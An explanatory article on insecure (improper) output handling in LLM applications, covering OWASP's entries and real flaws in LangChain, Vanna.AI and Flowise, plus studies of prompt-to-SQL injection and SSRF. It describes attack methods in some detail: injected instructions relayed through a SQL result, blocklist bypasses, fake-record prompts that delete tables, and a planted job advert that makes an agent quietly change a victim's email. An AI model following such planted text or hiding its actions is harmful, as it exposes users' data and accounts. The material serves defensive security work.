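# Insecure Output Handling in Applications Built on Large Language Models

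## What insecure output handling is and how OWASP has defined it

Insecure output handling is a security flaw in applications built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An application has the flaw when it passes a model's text to another program without checking or rewriting it first. The other program may run the text as code, send it to a database, fetch a URL it contains or display it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, ranked the flaw second on its 2023 list of the ten main risks to LLM applications. OWASP has called it improper output handling since the 2025 list.

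### A calculator that runs whatever comes back

Suppose a pupil asks a homework helper for the speed of a train that covers 240 kilometres in three hours. The application asks a model to turn the problem into an arithmetic expression, and the model returns "240 / 3". The application then passes that text to `eval`, a Python function that evaluates any expression it receives, and gets 80.

The application runs any Python expression the model returns, without checking that it is arithmetic. A Python expression can also read files or start other programs. A pupil who asks the model for an expression that lists the server's files may well get one, and the server will run it. This is called remote code execution (RCE), which means that an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine.

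Here, the Python interpreter is the *downstream system*, a program that receives a model's output and acts on it. The call to `eval` is the *sink*, the operation where untrusted text takes effect. A fix has to be applied before the text reaches the sink. For instance, the developer could use an *allow-list* that accepts only numbers, brackets and the four basic operators. A *blocklist* instead refuses certain dangerous words and permits everything else, so it fails on any dangerous expression its author did not think of.

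The damage depends on which downstream system receives the output. If the application puts the output into a database query written in the language SQL, an attacker can get the database to run commands that the developers did not intend. This is *SQL injection*. If the application fetches a web address that the model returned, the attacker can make the server send requests to machines that the attacker cannot reach directly, such as those inside a company's network. This is *server-side request forgery* (SSRF). If a browser displays the output as part of a trusted page, a script in the output can run in the visitor's browser, which is *cross-site scripting* (XSS). These flaws are all older than language models, but here the dangerous text comes from a new source, the model.

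### Two faults in one chain

The pupil has no permission to run code on the server, and no input field on the site passes text directly to `eval`. But the pupil writes the prompt that shapes the model's reply, and the application copies that reply into `eval`, so the pupil reaches the sink indirectly. Every OWASP draft and edition from 2023 to 2025 compares this to giving users "indirect access to additional functionality". The access is unreliable, since the model may refuse or return something else, but an attacker needs only one success and can keep rephrasing the prompt.

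*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application's. It is direct when the attacker types it into the application. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker hides the text in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so the victim is someone else. For example, a teacher might upload a worksheet from the internet that contains ten visible sums and a line of instructions in tiny white type, which the model reads but the teacher doesn't see.

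Prompt injection and insecure output handling often occur together, but either can occur alone. OWASP's early drafts include an example in which a job applicant hides text in a CV so that the model recommends the applicant to a recruiter. This is prompt injection but not insecure output handling, because no program acts on the recommendation.

Model output can be dangerous even when no attacker has tricked the model. OWASP's *LLM02*, the archived 2023 entry, describes a chat feature that turns users' requests into database queries. If a user asks it to delete all tables, the model writes the query and the application runs it. A more innocent request, such as clearing out last year's test orders, could do similar damage if the model leaves out the condition that limits the deletion to test orders. A prompt injection filter would not flag that request, but a rule that allows only read queries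 would block the deletion.

There is a good argument for putting most of the effort at the sink, which is better understood than the model. Models do not keep instructions apart from the material they read, and OWASP (2023) conceded in version 0.9 of its list that there is "no fully reliable way to prevent an attack within the LLM itself". At the sink, an application can use *output encoding*, which rewrites special characters so that the receiver treats text as data, not code. A browser then shows an angle bracket on the page instead of reading it as the start of a command. With a parameterised query, the application sends the database a fixed command and supplies the values separately, so a value cannot become a command. Prompts have no clean equivalent of these defences, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* by the software company Respan (2026), which takes the point from OWASP's latest edition.

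The argument is weaker when the output is meant to be code. A homework helper needs only sums, but developers also build assistants to write and run Python or SQL, and encoding that output into harmless text would break them. Developers can still limit the damage with a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what the code inside it can reach, and with *least privilege*, which means giving a component only the access its task needs. For example, a database account might be able to read orders but not delete them.

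### How the OWASP entry changed

OWASP's working group on LLM applications was about a month old when it released version 0.5 of its list in the summer of 2023. In that draft, OWASP (2023) said insecure output handling occurs when "plugins or apps accept LLM output without scrutiny", a plugin being an add-on that connects a model to another service. The full entry gave one example with a backend function and one with a browser, and recommended validating output that goes to the backend and encoding output that goes back to users. Its references already included a code-execution flaw in LangChain, a library for building LLM applications, and a way of stealing chat data through images in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text.

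The draft also called the flaw "a type of prompt injection vulnerability". Version 0.9, the release candidate, kept that phrase and the rest of the description. This classification was a harmful mistake because it suggests that a developer who stops prompt injection has also dealt with the sink, and the deleted tables are a counterexample.

Version 1.0 followed on 1 August 2023 and version 1.1 in October. The archived text no longer includes the phrase about prompt injection and defines the flaw as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling" of model outputs before they pass to other components. Sanitization means removing or neutralising dangerous content. Some wording seems to have changed slightly between the two versions. A copy of *LLM02* reposted on GitBook, apparently from version 1.0, has "external" prompt injection where the archived text has "indirect". It also lacks the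 later advice to take a "zero-trust approach", which means trusting no component by default.

OWASP published its 2025 list on 18 November 2024, moving the entry from second place to fifth and renaming it. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* keeps the 2023 definition, replaces "plugins" with "extensions", and otherwise only adds to the 2023 text.

| Part of the entry | 2023 text | Additions in 2025 |
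|---|---|---|
| Conditions that increase the impact | Excess privileges for the model; exposure to indirect prompt injection; plugins that do not validate inputs adequately | No proper encoding for different contexts; too little monitoring and logging; no rate limits or anomaly detection |
| Examples | Output entered into a system shell, `exec` or `eval`; JavaScript or Markdown that a browser interprets | SQL queries without parameters; file paths built from output; email templates without escaping |
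| Recommendations | Treat the model as any other user; follow OWASP's verification standard; encode output to users | Context-aware encoding; parameterised queries; Content Security Policy; logging and monitoring |
| Attack scenarios | A plugin that shuts down; a summariser that leaks data; deleted tables; a script in a web page | Malicious email templates; insecure generated code and invented software packages |

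Most of the additions are further sinks. File paths matter because an attacker who controls part of a path may be able to reach files outside the intended folder, which is called path traversal. SQL is less new than the table suggests, because OWASP already mentioned deleted database tables in 2023, though without any advice specific to databases.

OWASP gave no reason for the new name or the lower rank in either the entry or its supporting references. Sensitive information disclosure, supply chain risks and data poisoning all overtook output handling. Respan describes every edition before 2026 as the product of a community vote alone, so the fall shows that practitioners worried more about other risks, not that incidents had become rarer.

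OWASP's successor to the 2025 list is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The security company Invicti (2026) points out in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that improper output handling had the largest fall on the list, to tenth and last place. The category nevertheless grew to include terminals (the text windows in which programmers type commands) that obey control codes in a model's output, and programs that automatically fetch images or other resources named in that output. Respan adds that it also covers insecure code that assistants write at scale.

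For this edition, OWASP based three quarters of the ranking on the vote and one quarter on data about real incidents. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. (Vulnerability databases identify each flaw by a *CVE* number, and a *CVSS* score from 0 to 10 gives its severity.) Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs (2026) that the project had never before had enough data to consider in the decision.

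Invicti attributes the fall to tenth place to other risks becoming more urgent, rather than to this one shrinking. That is plausible, and there is another reason to distrust the ranking. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incident count alone, but OWASP kept it first, arguing that teams work hard to prevent it and so fewer clean exploits reach the databases. Incidents must also be difficult to classify. One that starts with a hidden instruction, passes through an unchecked sink and does its damage through excess permissions could reasonably go under several headings. Wilson's advice on the new edition, in a September announcement by OWASP (2026), was to assume that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable controls around what it can access and do, which is close to the reasoning behind the tenth-place entry.

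*Insecure Output Handling in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Naik, Naik and Naik, 2026) still used the old name in May 2026.

### Where the category ends

*Overreliance* means trusting a model's output to be accurate or appropriate when it may not be. If the model returns "240 × 3" and the pupil writes down 720 kilometres an hour, the pupil has relied on a wrong answer, but the software has handled the output safely. OWASP distinguished overreliance from insecure output handling in 2023 and did so again in the 2025 entry, though by then it had replaced its overreliance entry with one called Misinformation.

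*Excessive agency* means giving a model too much power to act. OWASP traces it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). A developer who connects the homework helper to the school's email system gives it excessive agency, because it doesn't need email to solve sums. The problem remains even if the application checks the format of every message before sending it.

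OWASP's own scenarios do not fit these boundaries very well. In one, a general-purpose model passes its response unchecked to an extension with administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance. Validation would help, but a prior question is whether a chatbot's replies should reach administrative functions at all. A summariser that leaks a user's data appeared in version 0.5 under both prompt injection and insecure output handling, though the details of the leak differed. In the strangest scenario, a web application displays a model's script to a victim without sanitising it. OWASP attributes this attack to "insufficient validation of prompts", although the failure was in handling the output.

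The invented packages are the clearest example of a problem that does not belong under output handling. In the 2025 scenario, a coding assistant recommends a software package that does not exist, an attacker may have published malware under that name, and a developer downloads it. The developer has trusted a false statement, which is overreliance by OWASP's definition. It would be an output handling problem if a program automatically installed whatever package the model named.

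### The seven recommendations

OWASP's advice in the 2025 entry comes down to this:

1. Treat the model as any other user, and validate its responses before they reach backend functions.
2. Follow OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, a detailed list of security requirements, on validation and sanitization.
3. Encode output that goes back to users, so that JavaScript or Markdown in it does not run.
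4. Match the encoding to the place where the output will go, such as HTML or SQL.
5. Use parameterised queries for all database operations that involve model output.
6. Set a strict *Content Security Policy* (CSP), a web page's instructions to the browser about which sources it may load content or scripts from.
7. Log and monitor outputs for unusual patterns that might indicate an attack.

OWASP offers no test results for any of these recommendations, and they differ in how much protection they give. Validation and encoding can prevent an attack. A CSP limits what a script can do once encoding has failed, and logging may only reveal the attack afterwards. OWASP's own scenario shows a gap in the fifth recommendation. Parameters protect a query when the developer writes it and the model only supplies values. When the model writes the whole query, the command to delete every table is part of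 the query and may contain no value to turn into a parameter.

OWASP's seven defences omit least privilege, even though OWASP lists excess privileges first among the conditions that make the flaw worse, and version 0.9 recommended least privilege under prompt injection. They also omit sandboxing, so a developer whose product must run model-written code has little guidance beyond the instruction to validate it.

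## Model output run as code: from LangChain to Flowise

By January 2023 the LangChain library included LLMMathChain, a component that worked much like the homework helper. It took a maths question in English, asked a model for Python code to answer it, and ran the code. The resulting flaw, CVE-2023-29374, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Developers of other tools were still making versions of the same mistake in 2026.

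### LangChain's maths tool

NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* (2023) describes the sequence. A user asks, say, for the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers. LLMMathChain inserts the question into a prompt template, a fixed block of instructions with a gap for the user's words, and sends the completed prompt to a model. The model replies with Python code, which LLMMathChain passes to `exec`, a Python function that runs whole programs, whereas `eval` handles a single expression. LLMMathChain then returns the result to the user.

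A trust boundary is the point where a program has to start checking what it receives. The design of LLMMathChain made sense only if the template was that point, turning whatever a user typed into a maths problem so that the model would return maths code. NVIDIA calls this assumption naive. The user's input could still shape the code the model returned, so the model's output was untrusted too. The trust boundary was therefore between the model and the interpreter, where nothing checked the code before it ran.

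In NVIDIA's demonstration, the testers told the model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, to repeat a piece of code exactly, rather than asking it a maths question. LLMMathChain ran the code and showed them the contents of a file. Almost any other Python code would have worked too.

A third party reported the flaw in a public LangChain GitHub issue on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed on 13 and 17 February. LangChain did not fix it promptly, so NVIDIA requested a CVE number at the end of March. MITRE (2023), which runs the CVE catalogue, published the record on 5 April.

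The sources differ on which versions were vulnerable. MITRE lists LangChain "through 0.0.131", while NVIDIA says the flaw was fixed as of 0.0.141. MITRE's record may give the newest version that anyone had checked when NVIDIA requested the CVE number. It is safest to treat the versions in between as vulnerable. NVIDIA's statement about the fix covers only the particular exploit its team had found.

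LangChain later moved the risky chains (its name for fixed sequences of steps like this one) from the core library to a separate package, `langchain_experimental`. These included the database and web request chains in which NVIDIA had found SQL injection and SSRF. Developers now had to choose to install the code, which was still unsafe.

NVIDIA calls prompt injection the core issue, but the weakness label on MITRE's record, which concerns output that a downstream component uses, is the better diagnosis. A stricter template might have led the model to refuse NVIDIA's wording, but the interpreter would still have run whatever the model produced in response to the next wording. NVIDIA's own advice to treat everything a model produces as potentially malicious supports this diagnosis. NVIDIA also recommends, as OWASP's entry does not, that each call to another service run with the lowest privilege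 of anyone who contributed text to the prompt. If an administrator asks an assistant to summarise a stranger's email, the assistant should therefore act with the stranger's permissions.

The score of 9.8 measures what an attacker could do, whether or not anyone has done it. In an assessment added to MITRE's record in February 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the technical impact as "total" and exploitation as "none".

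### Vanna.AI and the second prompt

Vanna.AI is a Python library that turns questions into SQL queries. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) reports a flaw in its charting feature that is worse than the SQL injection JFrog expected to find. After running a query, Vanna by default charts the results using code written by a model. One question therefore produces two prompts. The first asks for SQL. The second contains the user's question, the SQL and the column types of the results, and asks for Python code that uses the charting library Plotly. Vanna then runs the reply with `exec`.

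JFrog's first attempt failed. The researchers told the model to ignore its instructions and laugh. It did, but the database rejected the laughter as invalid SQL, so the process stopped before the chart step. They then asked for a valid query that only returned a sentence telling the model to put a line of their code at the top of every answer. The database accepted the query, and Vanna copied it into the second prompt. The model followed the instruction, and a function with "sanitize" in its name processed the resulting code without removing the line. `exec` then ran the line, which listed the files in the server's current directory.

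The database had accidentally served as a fairly strict format check. That check did not help here, because text that is harmless to a database can still be an instruction to a model, and the model's next reply went to a different sink.

Vanna's maintainer responded with a *Hardening Guide*, which explains that the default settings are meant for quickly setting up a personal trial. It recommends a login system and a read-only database account for anyone who opens the tool to other users. A login reduces the number of possible attackers, but a read-only account would not have stopped JFrog's attack, because the malicious query only read data.

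*CVE-2024-5565* (2024), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a score of 8.1. Tong Liu, a researcher who found the flaw independently, received a second CVE number for it. GitLab's advisory for that number, *CVE-2024-5826* (2024), identifies the root cause as the lack of a sandbox around the generated code.

### Flowise's blocklist

Flowise is an open-source tool for building LLM applications by dragging and connecting boxes on a screen. One box, the CSV Agent, answers questions about a spreadsheet file. Its developers knew that running model-written code was dangerous and took two precautions.

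GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026) describes how Flowise's CSV Agent runs code written by a model. The agent reads the CSV file, extracts the column names and types, and puts them in a prompt with the user's question. In the prompt, the model is instructed to write only operations from pandas and numpy, two Python libraries for handling data, and warned that the application will reject anything else. As a second precaution, a validator checks the reply against a blocklist of forbidden patterns and refuses to run it if one matches. Code that passes runs in Pyodide, a version of Python built for web browsers, but Flowise runs Pyodide on the server.

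The validator failed in at least three ways.

One pattern was supposed to reject any import of a module other than pandas or numpy. But a single import line in Python can name several modules and rename them. A line that named a permitted module first passed the check, even if it also imported a module that can run operating system commands. Researchers reported the flaw on 26 February 2026, according to *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) from Zero Day Initiative, the security company Trend Micro's programme for reporting flaws to vendors. Flowise fixed it in version 3.1.0.

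The next gap arose because JavaScript and Python handle unusual letters differently. The validator is written in JavaScript, whose patterns recognise the edges of words only in basic Latin characters, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-70470* (2026) explains. Python converts many lookalike characters into ordinary letters before it interprets a name. A forbidden word spelled with one lookalike letter could therefore pass the validator, and Python would still read it as the forbidden word. GitLab's *CVE-2026-70470* (2026) notes that this "reopens" the route that Flowise had patched in the CSV Agent, along with a similar one in its Airtable Agent.

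An attacker could exploit the third gap without disguising anything, because pandas was permitted and some of its functions are dangerous. VulnCheck's *Flowise before 3.1.3 Prompt Injection RCE via CSV Agent* gives the example of a function that reads JSON, a common data format. An attacker could use functions like this to send a dataset out of the server, reach internal services, or in some cases run code.

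On 23 April 2026, Dre Cura, one of the two researchers credited with the February report, reported that generated code could still get past the CSV Agent's validator. GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) identifies the tested version as 3.1.1, which came after the first fix, and gives a CVSS score of 9. OSV's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) gives 9.5 on the newer version of the scale. An attacker could exploit the flaw without logging in, by sending a prompt to an application that used the CSV Agent. Flowise fixed this flaw in version 3.1.3, along with the ones involving lookalike letters and pandas functions. The public advisory, Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), followed on 9 September.

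The validator is a blocklist, so an attacker needs only one dangerous expression that its author missed, and future versions of pandas might add new ones. Flowise's code is public, so the attacker can test expressions against a local copy of the validator and send the real server only one that passes. Instructing the model not to write dangerous code adds little protection, because the attacker also writes part of the prompt.

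Blocklists also reject harmless code. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents repair known flaws, including one in LlamaIndex, another library for LLM applications. The flaw let a model create files on the server by writing a database command that attached a new file. One agent's repair blocked the word "attach", so the application also rejected harmless queries containing it. LlamaIndex's developers had instead used a database feature that blocks the action itself, however the query is worded.

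Zero Day Initiative attributes both of Cura's findings to insufficient sanitization of the data that goes into the prompt. That doesn't help a developer much, because a question about a spreadsheet is free text, and no set of characters can be stripped out to make it safe. GitLab says the first flaw arose because Flowise ran the generated script without proper sandboxing, which suggests a fix that would work whatever the model wrote.

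### Fixed functions and sandboxes

Often the safest choice is not to run generated code at all. Suppose a shop's staff ask a spreadsheet assistant for average sales by region. The model could return the operation "average", the column "sales" and the grouping "region". The application checks that the operation is on its list of allowed operations and that both columns exist, then calls a function its developers wrote. An attacker who completely controls the model can get a wrong average, or an average of another column, but cannot read the server's files.

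Limiting the assistant to a list of permitted operations makes it less flexible, because it can answer only the questions its developers planned for, and each new kind of question means more work. The list also has to be narrow. Flowise's developers permitted everything pandas can do, a problem that a list of operations such as "average" and "sum" avoids.

Some products can't work within that limit because their users want arbitrary analysis or charts. They need a sandbox, and the Flowise case shows how easily a developer can appear to have one. When Pyodide runs in a browser, the browser provides the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* recommends sending the generated code from the server to the user's browser, which isolates it from both the server and the user's computer. Flowise ran Pyodide on the server without that isolation, so Python code could reach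 the surrounding JavaScript environment and, through it, the operating system.

Running the code in the browser reduces the load on the server, but the data must go to the user's machine, so this suits only data that the user may see in full. Many, but not all, Python packages work in the browser. The server must also treat any result that comes back as untrusted, because the user controls the browser.

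A sandbox on the server avoids these problems, but the operator has to pay for an isolated environment each time code runs, and users may have to wait while it starts. Somebody also has to decide what the code can reach. If the sandbox holds a customer list and can connect to the internet, malicious code can send the list out without escaping the sandbox. Blocking the connection prevents this, but it also breaks legitimate code that downloads a package or fetches exchange rates.

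Sandboxes also have bugs. Dify, another platform for building LLM applications, fixed an escape from its code sandbox in October 2024. According to vArmor, a project for hardening software containers, an attacker could use that flaw to gain full administrator rights inside the container around the sandbox, then try to break out of the container. Unlike in Vanna, where one flaw was enough, the attacker needed a second flaw to get that far.

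### How common these flaws are

Ma and colleagues asked how many vulnerabilities in LLM software involve a model. They collected 2,888 vulnerabilities from public databases, covering 230 open-source components, and five researchers read the records by hand. Only 41 needed a model somewhere in the exploit. The team calls these "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerabilities, and its dataset *LiLCVE*. Another 75 were in LLM-related systems but could be exploited without a model. The team left out cases with too little evidence, so the true number could be somewhat higher than 41.

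Generated code accounted for almost half of the 41. The last column below shows the repairs made by the most successful combination in the team's tests, the coding agent OpenHands with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex.

| How the model's output took effect | Vulnerabilities | Repaired by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| The application ran it as code or an expression | 20 | 15 |
| The application ran it as a database query | 7 | 2 |
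| It chose a tool or supplied the tool's inputs | 7 | 2 |
| The application displayed it unsafely | 4 | 1 |
| The application parsed it or used it to trigger other functions | 3 | 2 |

Of the 41, 51.2% were critical, the highest severity band. That figure probably overstates the danger of model output in general, because the team chose its components from a site that pays researchers for finding flaws, and researchers have good reason to look for serious ones.

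A repair counted only if it blocked several versions of the attack and left the software's normal functions working. The success rate averaged 25.8% across 20 combinations of agent and model, 10.8 percentage points lower than for the 75 vulnerabilities that needed no model. The most common failure was a patch that kept the software working but didn't block every version of the attack. Ma and colleagues suspect that generated code was easier to repair because a call to `exec` is easy to find. Better models have come out since, so current success rates are probably higher. Patches will still need testing against several versions of an attack, because a patch that stops the published one may not stop the next, as happened with Flowise.

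CVE-2026-8481 affects Langflow, a visual builder similar to Flowise. Users submit the code directly to the application and no model writes it, so the flaw is ordinary code injection rather than insecure output handling.

The distinction is not always clear. GitLab describes a second way to exploit the first Flowise flaw, in which an attacker who can log in configures Flowise to use the attacker's own server as its model. The server returns a malicious script, and Flowise runs it. No language model is involved, but Flowise still trusts the script as model output, and the same sandbox would contain the damage.

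### Old bugs or a new class

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, support the view that these are old bugs reached in a new way. They examined 295 GitHub security advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mentioned LLM-related components. They found no new kind of weakness in the code, and the most common weakness was code injection.

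They then labelled a random sample of 100 advisories with OWASP's 2025 categories. Twelve involved improper output handling, and ten of those also involved prompt injection, which helps explain why people confuse the two. Seven of the twelve involved both prompt injection and excessive agency, so a single incident often has three faults that a developer could fix.

Ma and colleagues argue that their 41 vulnerabilities form a distinct class. Official repairs for these changed a median of 43 lines of code, against 14 for the 75 others, and the agents' odds of repairing them were about 0.58 times those for the other group. But the ratio was 0.776 after the team adjusted for all its other factors together, such as programming language and severity, so part of the gap seems to come from other differences between the groups. Two thirds of the 41 already fit established categories of injection,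 which also weakens the case for a distinct class.

For a developer choosing a defence, it is more useful to see these as old bugs. Programmers knew long before LLMMathChain that they should not pass untrusted text to `exec`, and each gap in Flowise's blocklist would have been a gap in any blocklist for Python. Calling the problem new may lead people to look for a new solution, such as a better prompt, even though the established ones work.

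The case for a separate class is stronger when the goal is to find the flaws. A tool that searches code for a path from user input to `exec` can miss one that passes through a model, unless someone has configured it to treat the model's reply as untrusted. Public records don't help much either. Shifat and colleagues point out that GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a model was involved, so both teams had to sort their cases by hand.

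## Model output sent to databases and internal servers

A *text-to-SQL* tool lets people query a database in ordinary language by having a model write the SQL. LangChain's version, SQLDatabaseChain, ran whatever query the model returned. It was one of the three chains in NVIDIA's 2023 disclosure.

### From question to query

Suppose a visitor to a job site asks for the five best-paid jobs in London. SQLDatabaseChain puts the question into a template along with the names of the database's tables and columns. The template instructs the model to act as a PostgreSQL expert and write a query. SQLDatabaseChain copies the query out of the reply and runs it. It then adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again for an answer in English.

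The default template includes style advice, such as not fetching every column, but it doesn't forbid deleting or changing data. No code checks the query either.

NVIDIA reported the flaw to LangChain on 20 April 2023. Its original number, CVE-2023-32785, is no longer used, because INCIBE's *CVE-2023-32785* (2023) lists it as a duplicate of CVE-2023-36189. MITRE's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023) covers LangChain before version 0.0.247 and gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5. The score reflects only an attacker's ability to read data, so it is too low if the application's database account can also write.

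A similar flaw turned up later in a LangChain component for graph databases, which store records and the links between them. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024), an attacker could use prompt injection to delete all the data or read data belonging to other customers who share the system.

### Attacks on a job site

In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) built a small job site to test this design. Its chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a database account that could read and change every table. With LangChain's default template, plain requests to delete a table, change a record or list the users' details each worked in all 20 attempts.

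The researchers then added restrictions to the prompt, starting with a ban on changing data. The model refused a simple order to ignore its instructions and delete a table. But it complied in all 20 runs when the attacker's message contained a fake record of that command succeeding and then repeated the command. LangChain's template lays out a question, a query and a result in sequence, and the model continued the pattern.

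Another restriction was an instruction to the model to return only the logged-in user's data. In the study's preprint, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023), user 1 asked for user 2's email address. The model wrote a query for a row belonging to both users, which returned nothing. When user 1 claimed to be user 2, the attack worked every time.

Each indirect attack started with a job advert that contained instructions for the model. One advert made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs. This worked every time with SQLDatabaseChain and 60% of the time with LangChain's SQL agent, which can run several queries for one question. The other advert worked only on the agent, where it succeeded in every run. When a user asked about job descriptions, the agent read the advert, changed a victim's email address to the attacker's, and then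 answered the original question without mentioning the change. The attacker could then take over the account by resetting its password.

The team tried the attacks on seven models, two of which were too unreliable to run the agent. All the attacks worked on the other five, although with PaLM 2 and Llama 2 the chatbot either revealed the email change or got stuck repeating it. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate.

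Pedro and colleagues also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, with up to three hours for each. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 applicable combinations of application, model and attack. A small model trained to write malicious prompts succeeded in 11, nine against GPT-3.5 and two against GPT-4. The code of one application, Dataherald, blocked write queries, so attacks that changed data could not work, but the planted false answer still worked.

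### What a parameter protects

Consider a shop with two customers and this table of orders:

| Order | Customer | Item |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 (Ana) | Kettle |
| 102 | 2 (Ben) | Lamp |

Suppose Ana is logged in and asks the shop's assistant about her kettle. In a safe design, the application looks up her order with a *prepared statement*, a common form of parameterised query. The developer writes the query in advance, with placeholders for the customer number and the item. The application takes the customer number from Ana's login and the item from the model. If Ana gets the model to return "kettle" followed by a command to delete all orders, the database treats the whole text as an item name and finds no match.

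With SQLDatabaseChain, the model writes the whole query. Ana could get it to write a query for every order, or for the orders of customer 2. Both queries are valid, and putting the number 2 in a parameter would not help, because the database would still return Ben's lamp. Pedro and colleagues ruled out traditional tools against SQL injection because those tools look for untrusted text inserted into a developer's query, and here the developer writes no query. They recommend that developers write the queries themselves and use parameters.

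Even then, a parameter does not check whether the user is entitled to the record. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a real shop chatbot that took an order number from the conversation and looked it up with a fixed query. The application didn't check who had placed the order, and the numbers followed a predictable pattern, so anyone could ask for other customers' email and delivery addresses. The safe design above avoids this only because the customer number comes from Ana's login and not from the model.

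The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that treating the two attacks as alike can severely undermine defences. A text-to-SQL tool is exposed to both, and parameterised queries help only against SQL injection.

### Roles, parsers and views

Some tools have to let the model write whole queries, because users may ask anything. Three kinds of control can limit the damage:

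| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only role: the assistant's database account cannot change data | Deleting Ben's order | Reading Ben's order |
| Query parsing: a program examines each query and accepts only reads | Deleting Ben's order | Reading Ben's order; anything the parser misunderstands |
| Per-user view: the assistant can reach only the logged-in customer's rows | Reading Ben's order | Changes to Ana's own rows, if the account can write; tables without a view |

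The easiest first step is to give the application a read-only database role. LangChain's *Add security warning to experimental SQLDatabaseChain class* describes withholding database permissions as the most reliable way to stop unwanted commands, because the database then enforces the rule. In their preprint, Pedro and colleagues found the overhead negligible. They also note that such permissions cover whole tables, so an account that can read one customer's order can read every other order in the same table. PostgreSQL can also apply rules to individual rows, but they did not test that feature.

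Query parsing added 0.7 milliseconds on average in the published study. The program that checks a query may interpret it differently from the program that runs it, the same weakness that defeated Flowise's validator. Checking that a query starts with SELECT, the SQL command for reading data, isn't enough, because a SELECT query in PostgreSQL can call a function that changes data. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) mentions recorded flaws in which supposedly read-only tools could write data.

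For reads, the team built a program that replaces each mention of the orders table in the model's query with a subquery that selects only Ana's rows. She gets the kettle and not the lamp, however she words her request. The rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average. A view applies the same restriction inside the database, which is safer because a separate program might parse the query differently from the database. But the application must tell the database who is logged in, and the model's query must not be able to change that setting.

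A shop can stop every attack on the orders table described here by combining a read-only role with per-user views. These measures would not stop the false job advert, because the user who asked was entitled to read it. For that, Pedro and colleagues used a second model, an "LLM guard", to inspect query results before the main model saw them. The guard caught all 60 of the analysts' planted prompts and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. It also caught 99.55% of a larger set of 1,120 prompts, many of which a model had generated. These are good results, but nobody had written the prompts to fool the guard, and the researchers acknowledge in their preprint that a guard is itself open to prompt injection.

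The guard was much slower than the other controls. The published figure is about 0.43 seconds per check, but the reported total of 64.15 seconds for 60 prompts works out at 1.07 seconds per prompt. In a separate test in the preprint, the guard added 0.35 to 0.51 seconds on ten ordinary questions, increasing the response time by 8% to 20%.

The team's remaining defence was to load the user's own data into the prompt so that fewer database queries would be needed. This took 0.7 milliseconds in the preprint, though longer prompts cost more to process. The model could still query the database if the loaded data was insufficient, so a developer would also have to remove its access to the database to be sure of the protection.

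### APIChain and the wrong address

APIChain, another LangChain component in NVIDIA's disclosure, answers questions using a web service. A developer supplies the service's documentation, and the model uses it to write a URL for each question. The application fetches that URL, and the model turns the response into an answer.

NVIDIA's testers said in their message that a new query followed, and told the model to fetch a different address. The server fetched that address and returned its contents, an attack called server-side request forgery.

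The public records differ on which versions are affected. OSV's *CVE-2023-32786* (2023) lists versions up to 0.0.155, yet NVIDIA's attack worked on 0.0.193. GitHub's *GHSA-6h8p-4hx9-w66c* (2023) lists everything before 0.0.329, which fits NVIDIA's result. Miggo's *CVE-2023-32786* explains that the fix was a setting, enforced by LangChain's code, that limits the domains APIChain may contact. After an upgrade, LangChain's ready-made tools for weather, films, podcasts and news failed with an error because they lacked this setting, and a contributor had to add it to each one, as LangChain's *BUG Add limit_to_domains to APIChain based tools* records.

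### The TicketOracle experiment

In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested how readily newer models would make such requests. They built TicketOracle, a concert website whose assistant has one tool, which fetches any URL the model gives it. The same server runs an administration service that can list and delete users and doesn't ask for a password. The service accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, which blocks outsiders but not the assistant's tool.

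The attacker carried out four of the attacks directly through the chat. The attacker asked the assistant to test whether a network port was open, to read the user records, or to delete a record and confirm the deletion. In a "blind" version of the deletion, the service returned an empty response, so the researchers checked its log to see whether the request had arrived. For the fifth attack, they planted instructions in a concert review and had an ordinary user ask what people thought of the concert.

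They tried each attack ten times on each of seven models. They ran the direct attacks in this table with the ordinary prompt, and the planted review with a hardened prompt that listed the permitted URLs and told the model to refuse all others.

| Model | Port test | Read records | Delete | Blind delete | Planted review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
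| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
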